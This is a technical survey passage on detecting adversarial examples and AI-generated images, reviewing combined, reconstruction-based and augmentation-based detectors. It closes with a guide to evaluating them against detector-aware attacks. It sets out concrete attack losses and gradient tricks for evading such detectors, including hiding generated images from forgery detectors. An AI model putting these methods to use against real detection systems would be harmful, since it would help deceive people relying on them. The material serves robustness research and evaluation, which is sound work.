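Averaging can also hide the effect of the loss. Three of the ten groups behind each L2 average are DeepFool, HopSkipJump (which estimates gradients from the classifier's predictions) and a Carlini–Wagner attack. None of them uses the four losses, so their results are identical in every column. Feature squeezing's average AUC on CIFAR-10 is 0.137 lower for Gini than for cross-entropy when these attacks are included, and 0.197 lower with PGD alone.

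The most important limitation is that none of these attacks takes the detector into account, as *MEAD* acknowledges. A good worst-case score means a detector resists a wider range of detector-unaware attacks than usual. The capsule detectors caught every successful PGD attack on MNIST until Qin and colleagues added the reconstruction error to the loss. Adding more classification losses would not have tested for that weakness.

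### Combining detectors

If attacks with different losses evade different detectors, a defender might do better by combining several detectors. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, trained four small networks, each on clean images and PGD attacks using a different loss. Each network takes only the classifier's logits as input and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial. The networks generalise poorly on their own. For example, the one trained on attacks using the Gini loss detected none of the Fisher–Rao attacks at an L1 budget of 40.

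For a given image, let aₖ be the output of network k. The combined detector outputs the probability q that minimises

max over k of KL(aₖ ‖ q), where KL(a ‖ q) = a log(a/q) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − q))

The defender does not know which network to trust, so the method chooses the q with the smallest worst-case error, whichever network is right. Granese and colleagues prove that q is a weighted average of the networks' outputs, and compute new weights for each image with a numerical optimiser.

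With only two outcomes, adversarial and clean, the solution has a simpler form. KL(a ‖ q) is convex in a, so the worst-matching network is always the one with the lowest or the highest output, and the others have no effect. Setting the two divergences equal gives

log( q / (1 − q) ) = ( H(a_min) − H(a_max) ) / ( a_max − a_min ), where H(a) = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a)

If one or three of the four networks output 0.98 and the rest output 0.02, the combined output is 0.5. A single network can therefore raise the combined score substantially, which helps against an attack that only that network detects, but its false alarms raise the score just as much.

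Granese and colleagues compared the combination with NSS, which checks images for departures from the usual statistics of natural photographs and was the best supervised detector in *MEAD* by average AUC. On CIFAR-10, the combination had a higher worst-case AUC than NSS at every L1 and L2 PGD budget. At an L1 budget of 25, it scored 0.871, compared with 0.677 for NSS. NSS was slightly better at small L∞ budgets, which were close to the one it was trained on.

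The largest reported improvement, from an AUC of 0.094 to 0.889 at an L∞ budget of 0.125, has little to do with the choice of loss. The group of attacks at that budget includes Square Attack, against which NSS has an AUC of 0.094. NSS scores at least 0.993 against each of the other twelve attacks. Because its worst-case score came from a single attack, that score is hard to interpret without the individual scores.

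Adding feature squeezing as a fifth detector greatly raised the combination's AUC in the cases where the original four detectors had done worse than feature squeezing alone. At an L1 budget of 10, the AUC rose from 0.568 to 0.768. But feature squeezing alone scored 0.766 there, and the new combination came within 0.005 of feature squeezing's AUC in all seven cases in the paper, so feature squeezing seems to account for nearly all of the performance. Combining the original four detectors with NSS gives better evidence for the method. At an L∞ budget of 0.03125, the original combination scored 0.823, NSS scored 0.830, and the two together scored 0.899.

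*Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) presents the same combination for a defender who has ready-made detectors but no data. "Zero-shot" means that the combining step needs no training, although the four networks themselves were trained on adversarial examples. Switching to the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find the weights cut the time for one attack from 95 seconds to 5. A defender with no data would still have no clean images for setting the threshold.

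Granese and colleagues also give a bound on the detector's error on an attack that none of the networks has seen:

error on new attack ≤ error on known attacks + d + label disagreement

The last term is the chance that the old and new labelling rules disagree about whether an image is adversarial. The distance d, which ranges from 0 to 2, is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the known and new attacks assign to any set of images. With a 5% error on known attacks, a distance of 0.5 and no disagreement, the bound is 55%. Once d reaches 1, the bound is at least 100% and rules out no error rate. Two attacks with different losses may rarely produce the same images, which would put d close to 2. The bound is therefore unlikely to offer much assurance about a new loss.

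### Detector-aware attacks on the combination

The 2023 paper also includes detector-aware attacks, which target the classifier and either one of the networks or all four at once. A weight α controls how strongly these attacks follow the networks' gradients. The table gives worst-case AUCs on CIFAR-10, with α = 0.1 for the detector-aware attacks.

| Norm and budget | Detector-unaware | One network at a time | All four networks |
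|---|---|---|---|
| L1, 10 | 0.568 | 0.531 | 0.505 |
| L1, 25 | 0.871 | 0.540 | 0.478 |
| L2, 1 | 0.914 | 0.527 | 0.472 |
| L∞, 0.03125 | 0.823 | 0.453 | 0.402 |
| L∞, 0.125 | 0.889 | 0.486 | 0.385 |

At an L1 budget of 25, targeting one network at a time lowers the AUC from 0.871 to 0.540, and targeting all four lowers it to 0.478. Granese and colleagues had suggested that an attack using many losses without knowledge of the detector might be as damaging as a detector-aware attack. Their results do not support this for their combined detector, which withstands the four losses fairly well at this budget but fails once the attack also targets the networks.

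These attacks may not be the strongest available. The paper tests weights (α) of 0.1, 1, 5 and 10, and the smallest usually lowers the AUC the most. With all four networks as targets at an L1 budget of 25, the AUC rises from 0.478 at α = 0.1 to 0.688 at α = 10. A weight between 0 and 0.1 might lower it further. The paper also scores each weight separately. Counting an image as undetected if an attack with any of the weights evades the detector would be more consistent with worst-case scoring.

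Even attacks with no knowledge of the detector can be harder to detect than PGD with the four losses. Granese and colleagues also adapted AutoAttack to worst-case scoring. At an L1 budget of 25, the combination's AUC was 0.728 under AutoAttack, compared with 0.871 under PGD with the four losses.

Granese and colleagues argue that an attacker would need access to every network in the combination, and that the defender can always add another. In the 2024 paper, they suggest that redundancy could make such attacks too demanding, but leave this for future work. Carlini and Wagner's defeat of MagNet, which chose its autoencoder at random, is a reason to doubt this. When Granese and colleagues retrained the four networks on detector-aware attacks, the combination's AUC at an L∞ budget of 0.25 was 0.546, compared with 0.365 for the original networks under the attack on all four. The best individual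 retrained network reached only 0.362, so combining them helped, but an FPR95 of 73% is still far too high for practical use.

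## 2024 to 2026: Reconstruction scores under attacks that target them

The combined detector of Granese and colleagues was trained on adversarial examples, and it failed once the attack loss included its networks. Researchers have since run similar tests on detectors trained only on clean images, including one that reconstructs a classifier's hidden layers. These detectors catch nearly all standard attacks, but most detector-aware attacks evade them at the common perturbation budget of 8/255. Attacks have been even more successful against related detectors that use reconstruction error to recognise AI-generated images.

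### Recovery Testing

The detector by Yun and colleagues uses small networks, trained on clean images, to rebuild a classifier's earlier layers from its last hidden layer. If zₖ is the output of layer k, z_L is the output of the last hidden layer and Rₖ is the network that rebuilds zₖ from it, the reconstruction error at layer k is

eₖ(x) = ‖zₖ(x) − Rₖ(z_L(x))‖²

Yun and colleagues expect an attack to disturb a few layers strongly, so their score, Recovery Testing (RT), combines the size of the errors with their concentration:

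RT(x) = ( log K − H(w) ) · log( (1/K) Σₖ eₖ(x) )

Here K is the number of rebuilt layers, w is the softmax of the K errors, and H(w) = −Σₖ wₖ log wₖ is the entropy of w. When all the errors are equal, the entropy is log K, so the first factor is zero. As one error grows much larger than the others, the entropy falls towards zero, so the first factor rises towards log K.

If three layers have errors of 2, 2 and 2, the score is 0. If the errors are 1, 1 and 4, the average is still 2, but the third layer gets about 91% of the softmax weight, and the score is 0.73 × 0.69, or 0.51. An attack can therefore bring the score to 0 by evening out the errors across layers without reducing their average. When the average error is below 1, the logarithm is negative, so greater concentration lowers the score.

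The size of the errors matters much more than their concentration. Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, removing the size term lowered the average AUC by 0.10, while removing the concentration term lowered it by 0.01.

### The logit test

Recovery Testing cannot check the logits, because no later layer exists from which to rebuild them. Yun and colleagues therefore add a second score, Logit-layer Testing (LT). It makes up to six altered copies of the image and compares the change in the prediction with the change in the hidden layers:

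LT(x) = (1/G) Σ_g log( H(p(x)) · ‖o − p(W_g x)‖² / Δ_g(x) )

G is the number of copies, W_g is the transformation that makes copy g, and p gives the classifier's probabilities. The vector o has a 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere, and Δ_g(x) is the average squared change in the hidden layers. The full formula adds small constants to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The transformations initially leave the image unchanged, and training on clean images adjusts them to minimize the score. A high score means a small change in the hidden layers goes with a large change in the prediction.

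The factor H(p(x)), the entropy of the classifier's output, matters most against cross-entropy attacks. Without it, the logit test's AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.594 against PGD, and from 0.996 to 0.571 against AutoAttack. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the margin loss, it fell only from 0.971 to 0.898. Cross-entropy pushes the classifier to extreme confidence, so the test probably detects these attacks by their abnormally low entropy. An attack that aimed for ordinary confidence would remove this signal.

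To combine the scores, Yun and colleagues find each score's percentile among clean images, convert it to the matching value of a standard normal distribution, and add the squares:

RLT(x) = RT_norm(x)² + LT_norm(x)²

Squaring makes an unusually low score as suspicious as an unusually high one. If the two scores were independent on clean images, a 5% FPR would put the threshold at about 6, and either score could trigger the detector alone if it were 2.45 standard deviations from the middle of the clean range. An attacker therefore has to keep both scores near values typical of clean images.

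### Results against standard attacks

The table gives the AUC of each test on CIFAR-10. None of these attacks takes the detector into account.

| Attack | What it optimises | L∞ budget | Recovery Testing | Logit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Cross-entropy, one step | 0.05 | 0.9993 | 0.9750 |
| PGD | Cross-entropy | 0.02 | 0.9689 | 0.9861 |
| Carlini–Wagner | Margin loss | 8/255 (0.031) | 0.9999 | 0.9708 |
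| AutoAttack | Several losses | 8/255 | 0.9999 | 0.9960 |
| Square | Random search on the classifier's outputs | 8/255 | 0.8538 | 0.9747 |

The rows do not isolate the effect of the loss, because the budgets differ. PGD has the smallest budget, and Recovery Testing generally improves as the budget grows, so its lower AUC against PGD may be due to the budget rather than to cross-entropy. Square is a clearer exception because it has the same budget as AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

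Recovery Testing detects AutoAttack almost perfectly, even though AutoAttack includes Square. AutoAttack runs Square last, and only on images for which its other attacks have failed. On an undefended classifier, few or no such images remain. Testing with AutoAttack alone would therefore miss Recovery Testing's weakness to Square, which worst-case scoring would reveal if it treated Square as a separate attack.

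The logit test closes much of the gap, and the combined detector's AUC against Square is 0.960. Cutting the reconstruction networks from five layers to two also raised Recovery Testing's AUC on Square by 0.11, but lowered it on PGD by 0.02. A defender with only clean images could not have known to make that change. Yun and colleagues also call their choice of layers "optimal" in terms of test AUC, which suggests that attacked images influenced it. Using the same starting layer for both tests instead lowered the average AUC by only about 0.01.

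### Adding the score to the attack loss

Yun and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. They first ran orthogonal PGD, which removes from each step the part that would undo progress on the other goal. They also ran PGD on a weighted sum:

minimise −CE(x + δ, y) + λ · RLT(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

The conversion to percentiles blocks the gradient because it is a staircase function that becomes flat beyond the most extreme clean images. Yun and colleagues therefore used BPDA, computing the score with the exact conversion and its gradient with a straight line. They ran 50 steps from a random start and repeated the attack five times for each λ. The table gives system robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still classifies correctly or the detector flags.

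| Attack on the combined detector | 5% FPR | 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal PGD | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.25 | 23.4% | 74.8% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | 22.6% | 73.0% |
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | 20.7% | 68.5% |

At a 5% false positive rate, the weighted attack gets 77% to 79% of images past the whole system. The same detector has an AUC of 0.9999 against AutoAttack at the same budget.

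The attack became stronger with every increase in λ, and 1 was the largest value in the sweep, so a larger λ might work better. One likely reason for the trend is that cross-entropy has no upper limit while the detector's score does. With 5,000 clean images for the percentiles, the normal values cannot go beyond about ±3.72, so the combined score cannot exceed about 28. At λ = 0.25, the largest possible penalty is about 7. The attack can offset that penalty by lowering the true class's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million, which does not change the label.

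Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points over five runs at λ = 1 and 5% FPR. Robust accuracy would be lower than these averages if an image counted as undetected when it evaded detection in any run or at any λ. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the attack substantially challenges their detector, and list restarts and stronger detector-aware attacks as future work.

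Orthogonal PGD needs no λ, but here the weighted attack was stronger at all three fixed values of λ tested. The two attacks also give different results on whether combining the tests helps. At 50% FPR, orthogonal PGD left robust accuracy at 55% to 56% when the detector used only one test and the attack targeted that test, compared with 80.8% when the detector combined the tests. Under the weighted attack, robust accuracy was 75.6% with Recovery Testing alone, 68.5% with the combination and 46.5% with the logit test alone. Whether a defender adds the logit test to Recovery Testing could therefore depend on which attack they use for evaluation.

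### Opposed gradients

Yun and colleagues tested whether fooling the classifier conflicts with evading the detector, using 1,000 images on which ordinary PGD had already succeeded. For each image, they computed the cosine between the gradient of the classification term and the gradient of the squared Recovery Testing score. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The median was −0.762, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of the images. A small step that makes the classifier more wrong therefore nearly always raises the Recovery Testing score.

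This conflict makes the attack harder but does not block it. At a cosine of −0.762, removing the conflicting part of a gradient leaves √(1 − 0.762²), or about 65%, of its length. On clean images, where an attack starts, the median cosine was −0.031. The gradients of Recovery Testing and the logit test showed no consistent conflict, with a median cosine of −0.053 on the attacked images.

The choice of classification loss may also create part of the conflict. Unlike cross-entropy, the margin loss with κ = 0 would have zero gradient on these 1,000 images, because the classifier already misclassifies them. An attack using this loss could use every step to fool the detector until the label was about to change back to the correct one. Yun and colleagues report neither this attack nor the feature-matching attack of Tramèr and colleagues, which could also defeat a detector that reconstructs hidden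 layers.

### A query attack and a stronger classifier

Yun and colleagues also ran SimBA, a gradient-free attack that changes the image a little at a time and keeps the changes that lower the classifier's confidence in the true class. After 1,000 queries, the classifier alone was correct on 5.5% of images, while the system with the detector had a robust accuracy of 97.6% at a 5% false positive rate.

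SimBA used the classifier's outputs but not the detector's score. The result shows that the detector catches this kind of detector-unaware attack. It cannot show whether the detector's gradients mislead PGD, because SimBA was not designed to lower the score. A query attack could test that if it also had access to the score, or at least to the detector's decision to accept or reject each image.

The detector looks much stronger on a classifier trained to resist attacks, where robust accuracy under the weighted attack was 93.3% to 93.6% at 5% FPR. Yun and colleagues do not give that classifier's accuracy without the detector, so the detector's contribution is unclear. At λ = 1, raising the FPR from 5% to 50% added only 3 percentage points to robust accuracy, which would make sense if most attacks had already failed against the classifier. With three other such classifiers, robust accuracy under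 a detector-aware attack ranged from 74.6% to 83.1%, so the 93% figure may not apply to other models.

### Comparison with BEYOND

Yun and colleagues compare their detector with BEYOND. He, Yang and colleagues designed BEYOND to work without adversarial examples and described it in *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2022), which they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2024. BEYOND makes 50 altered copies of the image, using changes such as rotation and colour shifts, rather than reconstructing it. It passes the copies to a second network that has learned to represent altered copies of an image similarly. It flags the image if too few copies get the classifier's label, or if too few have a representation close to that of the original.

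In the tests by Yun and colleagues, BEYOND's AUC was between 0.989 and 0.993 on all five standard attacks, including Square. But BEYOND has 11.9 times as many parameters as the classifier, compared with 1.5 times for the combined layer tests.

The detector-aware loss in the BEYOND paper covers the classifier and both checks:

minimise CE(x′, t) + meanᵢ CE(x′ᵢ, t) − α · meanᵢ sim(x′ᵢ, x′)

t is the target class, x′ᵢ is copy i of the attacked image x′, and sim is the cosine similarity of their representations. CE applies to the attacked classifier in the first term and to the other network in the second. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the AUC was 0.906 at α = 0, 0.885 at α = 1 and 0.916 at α = 10, and rose further at larger values. He and colleagues used α = 1 from then on. They tested no values between 0 and 1 or between 1 and 10, so the strongest attack may use a value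 in one of those ranges.

The BEYOND paper argues that the detector resists informed attackers because its two checks pull the attack in opposite directions, so their gradients cancel. It reports conflict rates of roughly 50% as evidence. If this is the share of pixels where the two gradients have opposite signs, as the paper's illustration suggests, the evidence is weak, because two unrelated gradients would also disagree on about half of the pixels.

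Orthogonal PGD gives a less favourable picture. The table shows system robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | ε = 0.01, 5% FPR | ε = 0.01, 50% FPR | ε = 8/255, 5% FPR | ε = 8/255, 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEYOND | 88.4% | 98.8% | 13.8% | 48.2% |
| Combined layer tests | 75.4% | 99.6% | 33.7% | 80.8% |

BEYOND is better at the smaller budget and 5% FPR, and the combined layer tests are clearly better at 8/255. Neither would be adequate alone at 8/255 if false alarms must be rare. As with the layer tests, adding a classifier trained to resist attacks raises BEYOND's figure at 8/255 and 5% FPR sharply, to 94.5%.

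### Detectors with less demanding tests

In *Pulling Back the Curtain*, Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025) propose U-CAN, which adds small networks to a classifier's hidden layers and trains them on clean images to separate the classes. An existing detector then flags images that lie far from the usual clusters. Mizrahi and colleagues tested U-CAN against FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, at perturbation budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. They did not test a detector-aware attack, so their results are comparable only to the standard-attack results above.

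Mizrahi and colleagues measure performance with F1, which is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and detection rate R. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7%. At 8/255, U-CAN combined with a nearest-neighbour detector averaged 76.9% against FGSM, 91.7% against PGD, 86.6% against Carlini–Wagner and 83.6% against AutoAttack. These averages are optimistic for an unsupervised detector, because Mizrahi and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 separately for each attack, model and dataset, which a defender could do only with labelled attacks.

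The comparison with feature squeezing is also doubtful. Two of feature squeezing's F1 scores against Carlini–Wagner at 16/255 are 2.7% and 11.2%. Flagging every image would give 66.7%, so the search for the best threshold evidently did not include that option. Using 66.7% for those two results would raise feature squeezing's average from 64.8% to about 78% and cut U-CAN's lead from 21 percentage points to about 8.

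*MedFedPure* (2025) uses a masked autoencoder, which sees only part of an image and predicts the rest, to find attacked medical images. It ranks the images in a dataset by reconstruction error and sends a fixed top percentage to a second model for cleaning. This avoids setting a threshold but requires a guess about how common attacks are. If the system selects the top 10% of images, it can catch at most a third of the adversarial images when 30% of the dataset is adversarial, and it still selects 10% when there are no attacks.

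### AI-generated images: the attack runs the other way

Reconstruction error can also help tell AI-generated images from photographs. Many image generators contain an autoencoder, which usually rebuilds the generator's own images more accurately than it rebuilds photographs. A detector can therefore treat a low error as a sign that an image is AI-generated.

To hide a generated image, an attacker only has to raise the reconstruction error. There is no separate classifier to fool, so there is no second goal and no λ to choose. An attacker facing a detector of adversarial examples has to keep the error low and also make a classifier give the wrong label. Hiding a generated image also leaves more room to change the error, which has no fixed upper limit but cannot fall below zero. Success in hiding generated images is therefore only indirect evidence that an adversarial example could evade a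 reconstruction-based detector.

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, compare two attack losses on the same three detectors. With an autoencoder made of an encoder E and a decoder D, the attack maximises one of these:

latent loss = ‖E(x) − E(x + δ)‖₂

pixel loss = LPIPS( x + δ, D(E(x + δ)) )

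LPIPS is a distance that uses a neural network's features to approximate how different two images look. The latent loss changes the autoencoder's internal code for the image, while the pixel loss directly increases the reconstruction error.

AEROBLADE, the simplest of the three detectors, uses the LPIPS distance between an image and its reconstruction. HFI subtracts the error of a blurred copy, which reduces the influence of plain backgrounds. RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy. Demchenko and colleagues used 300 generated images and 100 photographs, and altered only the generated images, using 20 steps of PGD. The AUC of all three detectors generally fell to 0.5 or below at an L∞ budget of 3/255 or 4/255.

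The pixel loss was clearly stronger than the latent loss. A large change in the latent code does not guarantee a large reconstruction error, because the decoder may still reconstruct the altered image accurately from the new code. With the latent loss, HFI's AUC on Midjourney images stopped falling at about 0.4 when HFI used the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder. Replacing LPIPS with mean squared error in the pixel loss made the attack considerably weaker, though it still worked in most settings.

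Demchenko and colleagues describe RDD as the most robust detector and AEROBLADE as the least. But the pixel loss is essentially AEROBLADE's own score, and neither loss includes HFI's blurred copy or RDD's rotated copy, so the ranking may partly reflect how closely the losses match each detector's score. A fair comparison would also attack HFI and RDD with losses based on their own scores.

They also conclude that the pixel attack is easier to see than the latent attack. At a budget of 3/255, the LPIPS distance between the original and attacked images was about 0.38 for the pixel loss and 0.24 for the latent loss. However, the pixel attack follows LPIPS gradients, so it may distort that measure more than what a person sees. Structural similarity, which the attack did not optimise, was about 0.96 for both.

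### Lowering the error as well as raising it

In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) come closer to the adversarial-example setting because they attack in both directions, raising the error on generated images and lowering it on photographs. Besides AEROBLADE, they test DIRE and LaRE², which both pass their errors to a trained classifier. DIRE uses a diffusion model to turn an image into noise and back. LaRE² adds noise to a compressed version of the image and measures how well a diffusion model predicts that noise.

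The attack maximises cross-entropy on the detector's final decision, using gradients computed through the whole reconstruction. DIRE's reconstruction has many steps, and storing them all would take too much memory. Jiang and colleagues therefore use the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards and uses the same amount of memory for any number of steps.

Each detector was tested on images from four generators, using 5,000 photographs and 5,000 generated images each time. After 100 steps of Auto-PGD at 8/255, accuracy was close to 0% in every case. At 1/255, AEROBLADE's accuracy was about 20%. *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025) had credited diffusion reconstruction with resisting white-box attacks and proposed adding DIRE to make detectors more robust, but the near-zero accuracy shows that DIRE does not resist an attacker who can follow gradients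 through its full reconstruction.

An accuracy near 0% on a balanced test means that the attack also succeeded on nearly all the photographs. AEROBLADE's score is the reconstruction error, so the attack must have lowered the photographs' errors below the threshold. A small perturbation can therefore make an autoencoder reconstruct an image more accurately. An adversarial example needs this to evade a reconstruction-based detector, but it must also change an image classifier's label, which this attack did not have to do.

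Jiang and colleagues also tried training DIRE and LaRE² on attacked inputs. DIRE's accuracy under attack stayed at 0% for three generators and reached 3.4% for the fourth, while LaRE²'s ranged from 23.1% to 90.3%. These results probably understate what such training could do, because neither detector trained on the full attack it later faced. To save computation, Jiang and colleagues altered DIRE's reconstruction differences directly instead of the images, and ignored the gradient through LaRE²'s error calculation.

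When the attacker had neither the detector's method nor its training data, accuracy was about 50%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the detector putting every image in one class, which gives exactly 50% on a balanced test. AEROBLADE labels pure noise as real, so it probably labelled all the attacked images as real too. In that case, the transferred attacks raised the error on generated images but did not lower it enough on photographs. Lowering the error may therefore require the defender's autoencoder or a close copy. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders of their own to serve as close copies when they attacked MagNet.

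## How to run an evaluation that does not overstate a detector

A detector can score well because it is good or because the attack was bad, and the detection rate alone is not enough to tell which. A careful tester therefore checks the attack before drawing conclusions about the detector. The order of the steps matters because an early mistake can make every later result meaningless.

### Threat model, budget and threshold

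The tester starts by writing down the threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to disprove. They recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works.

The budget should be standard so that other researchers can compare results. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the budgets of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers trained to resist attacks. They are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, 8/255 in L∞ for CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. Some budgets are too large for a meaningful test. With an L∞ budget of 0.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, an attack can turn any image plain grey.

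The tester then sets the threshold τ on separate clean images and keeps it fixed for every attack. Carlini and colleagues also ask for a ROC curve to show how many clean images the system rejects at other thresholds.

### Checking the attack on the classifier alone

Before adding the detector, the tester should check that an attack with each loss defeats the undefended classifier. This is not hard at the usual budgets. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) lowered an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0% with 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy. If another loss fools a similar classifier on only 60% of images, the problem is probably the loss or the optimiser, as it may have been for the KL and Fisher–Rao attacks in *MEAD*. A detection rate measured on that 60% is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against a well-run attack with the same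 loss.

The 2019 guidelines include several cheap checks:

- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. At 8/255, attacks that use gradients usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1/255.
- Ten or more random starting points have worked well in earlier studies.
- The tester should compare gradient-free and gradient-based attacks image by image, because averages can hide cases where only the gradient-free attack succeeds.
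- A new attack should be able to break a defence that researchers already know to be weak.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every check and some of the strongest defences do not satisfy all of them.

Pintor and colleagues turned similar advice into six automatic tests, which they call indicators.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Usual fix |
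|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Approximate the faulty component with BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average the loss over random changes |
| Silent success | An earlier image in the search succeeded, but the final one does not | Return the best image found |
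| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the simplified model that the attack used, but not the real system | Include the whole defence in the loss |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

The tester runs the first two on about ten images before the main attack, because running that attack on a broken gradient would waste computation. The next three use the results of the main attack. The last is for an attack that still fails after that, and it also needs only about ten images.

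The indicator for incomplete optimisation uses the lowest loss found so far at each step. If that value falls from 5 to 1 over 100 steps and is 1.2 after step 90, the last ten steps produced 0.2/4, or 5%, of the improvement, so the optimisation is incomplete.

Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular attack libraries returned the last image of the search even if an earlier one had succeeded, a fault known as silent success. Anyone testing a detector needs to fix this and also change the success condition. The attack should save any image that both fools the classifier and passes the detector, whatever its loss.

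A detector-unaware attack uses only the classifier as its simplified model, so every such attack that the detector catches triggers the transfer failure indicator. A high detection rate against these attacks is therefore a reason to continue testing.

### Several losses at the same budget

The tester next runs attacks with several detector-unaware losses, keeping the budget, steps and number of starts the same so that these settings can't explain a difference between two losses. Cross-entropy, the DLR loss, the Gini loss and the margin loss at several values of κ make a reasonable set. Adding nearly identical attacks, such as BIM alongside PGD, contributes little.

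Pintor and colleagues tested two detectors on 100 images each and showed how much the choice of loss can matter. One detector came from the defence whose designers had left the sign operation out of PGD. Its robust accuracy was 77% under the original attack. Auto-PGD lowered that to 3% with cross-entropy but only to 68% with DLR, and a repaired version of the original attack lowered it to 1%.

The other detector, Deep Neural Rejection, treats "adversarial" as an extra class. Its robust accuracy was 75% under the original attack, 20% under Auto-PGD with DLR and 2% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. The detector gives nearly equal scores to all classes when an image is unlike its training data, so the denominator of DLR becomes tiny and the loss becomes unstable. DLR had been the better loss on several of the classifiers Croce and Hein tested, so a tester cannot choose a loss based on how well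 it worked against other models.

### Attacking the detector's score

Before attacking the classifier and the detector together, the tester should check that the attack can evade the detector alone. This means running PGD on the score s(x) with no classification term, starting from images that the detector flags, such as noisy photographs and clean images flagged by mistake. The score should fall because the attack has no other objective. If it does not change, the gradient is probably faulty, and a combined attack would fail for the same reason.

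Another check is to replace the autoencoder with one that copies its input. The reconstruction error is then always zero, so the detector never flags anything. The combined attack should succeed as often as an attack on the classifier alone. If it succeeds less often, the attack code contains a mistake.

The tester can run the combined loss over a range of weights λ, with several starts at each. The range should be wide enough that the undetected rate peaks inside it. If the best λ is the largest one tried, as it was in the attack on Recovery Testing and its companion logit test, a larger one might do better. The tester should also run both selective and orthogonal PGD, since neither beats the other on every detector.

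Carlini and Wagner used another method that needs no λ. They treated the classifier and detector as one network with an extra class for flagged images, whose logit is

Z_flag = (D(x) + 1) · max Zᵢ

where D(x) is positive if the detector flags the image and negative if it does not. For a reconstruction-based detector, a natural choice is D(x) = (E(x) − τ)/τ, which makes the extra logit E(x)/τ times the largest ordinary one. If the largest ordinary logit is 5, an error 20% above the threshold gives an extra logit of 6, so the combined network outputs "flagged". An error 20% below gives 4, so it outputs the ordinary class. The attacker can then use the targeted margin loss on the combined network, and the loss always works on whichever class is the main obstacle. The formula needs the largest ordinary logit to be positive.

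A fixed set of attacks will still miss weaknesses specific to one design. Tramèr and colleagues began each of their re-evaluations by reading the paper for reasons the defence might fail. An evaluator who did the same would try the feature-matching attack on a detector that reconstructs hidden layers, and would attack each wrong class separately on one that uses the predicted class.

For detectors that use randomness, the guidelines suggest first fixing the random choices and confirming that the attack works, then restoring the randomness and averaging the gradient over many draws. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) gives a recent example from a related problem, cleaning the web pages that an AI agent sees. For defences that use randomness, its attack averages over two noise draws per step, and its results use fresh draws. Each page is scored by its worst result across two kinds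 of perturbation and an earlier attack that did not go through the defence. On 60 pages, accuracy with JPEG compression as the defence fell from 40.0% under the earlier attack alone to 8.3% in the worst case, and accuracy with added noise fell from 39.6% to 12.1%.

Fresh random draws also prevent a tester from understating the detector. Suppose a randomized detector flags an attacked image 90% of the time. A tester who scores the image 20 times and keeps the lowest score will record it as undetected 88% of the time, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88. The worst case should be taken over different attacks on the image, not over the detector's random draws.

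### A worked report for 1,000 images

Let u(x, a) be 1 if attack a on image x fools the classifier and passes the detector, and 0 otherwise. The worst-case undetected rate for n images is

(1/n) Σₓ maxₐ u(x, a)

The evaluation takes the maximum over attacks for each image, then averages over images, so an image counts as a success for the attacker if any attack on it gets through. Carlini and colleagues recommend this order because an attacker can choose a different attack for each image.

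In this hypothetical example, a tester attacks 1,000 images that the classifier labelled correctly, using an L∞ budget of 8/255, and sets the detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate. The attack fools the classifier on all 1,000 images with each loss function.

| | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Margin loss plus reconstruction error | Worst case per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected images | 40 | 70 | 310 | 350 |
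| Undetected rate | 4% | 7% | 31% | 35% |
| System robust accuracy | 96% | 93% | 69% | 65% |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Across the three losses, 420 of 3,000 attacks get past the system, a mean undetected rate of 14%. But those 420 attacks cover 350 of the 1,000 images, so the worst-case rate is 35%. Adding more weak attacks would lower the mean without making the detector any safer.

The combined loss produces most of the undetected attacks, but the two detector-unaware losses evade the detector on 40 images where the combined loss fails. Reporting only the strongest loss would give 31% and leave out those images. Without the combined loss, the worst case could be at most 11%, because the other two losses have only 110 undetected attacks between them.

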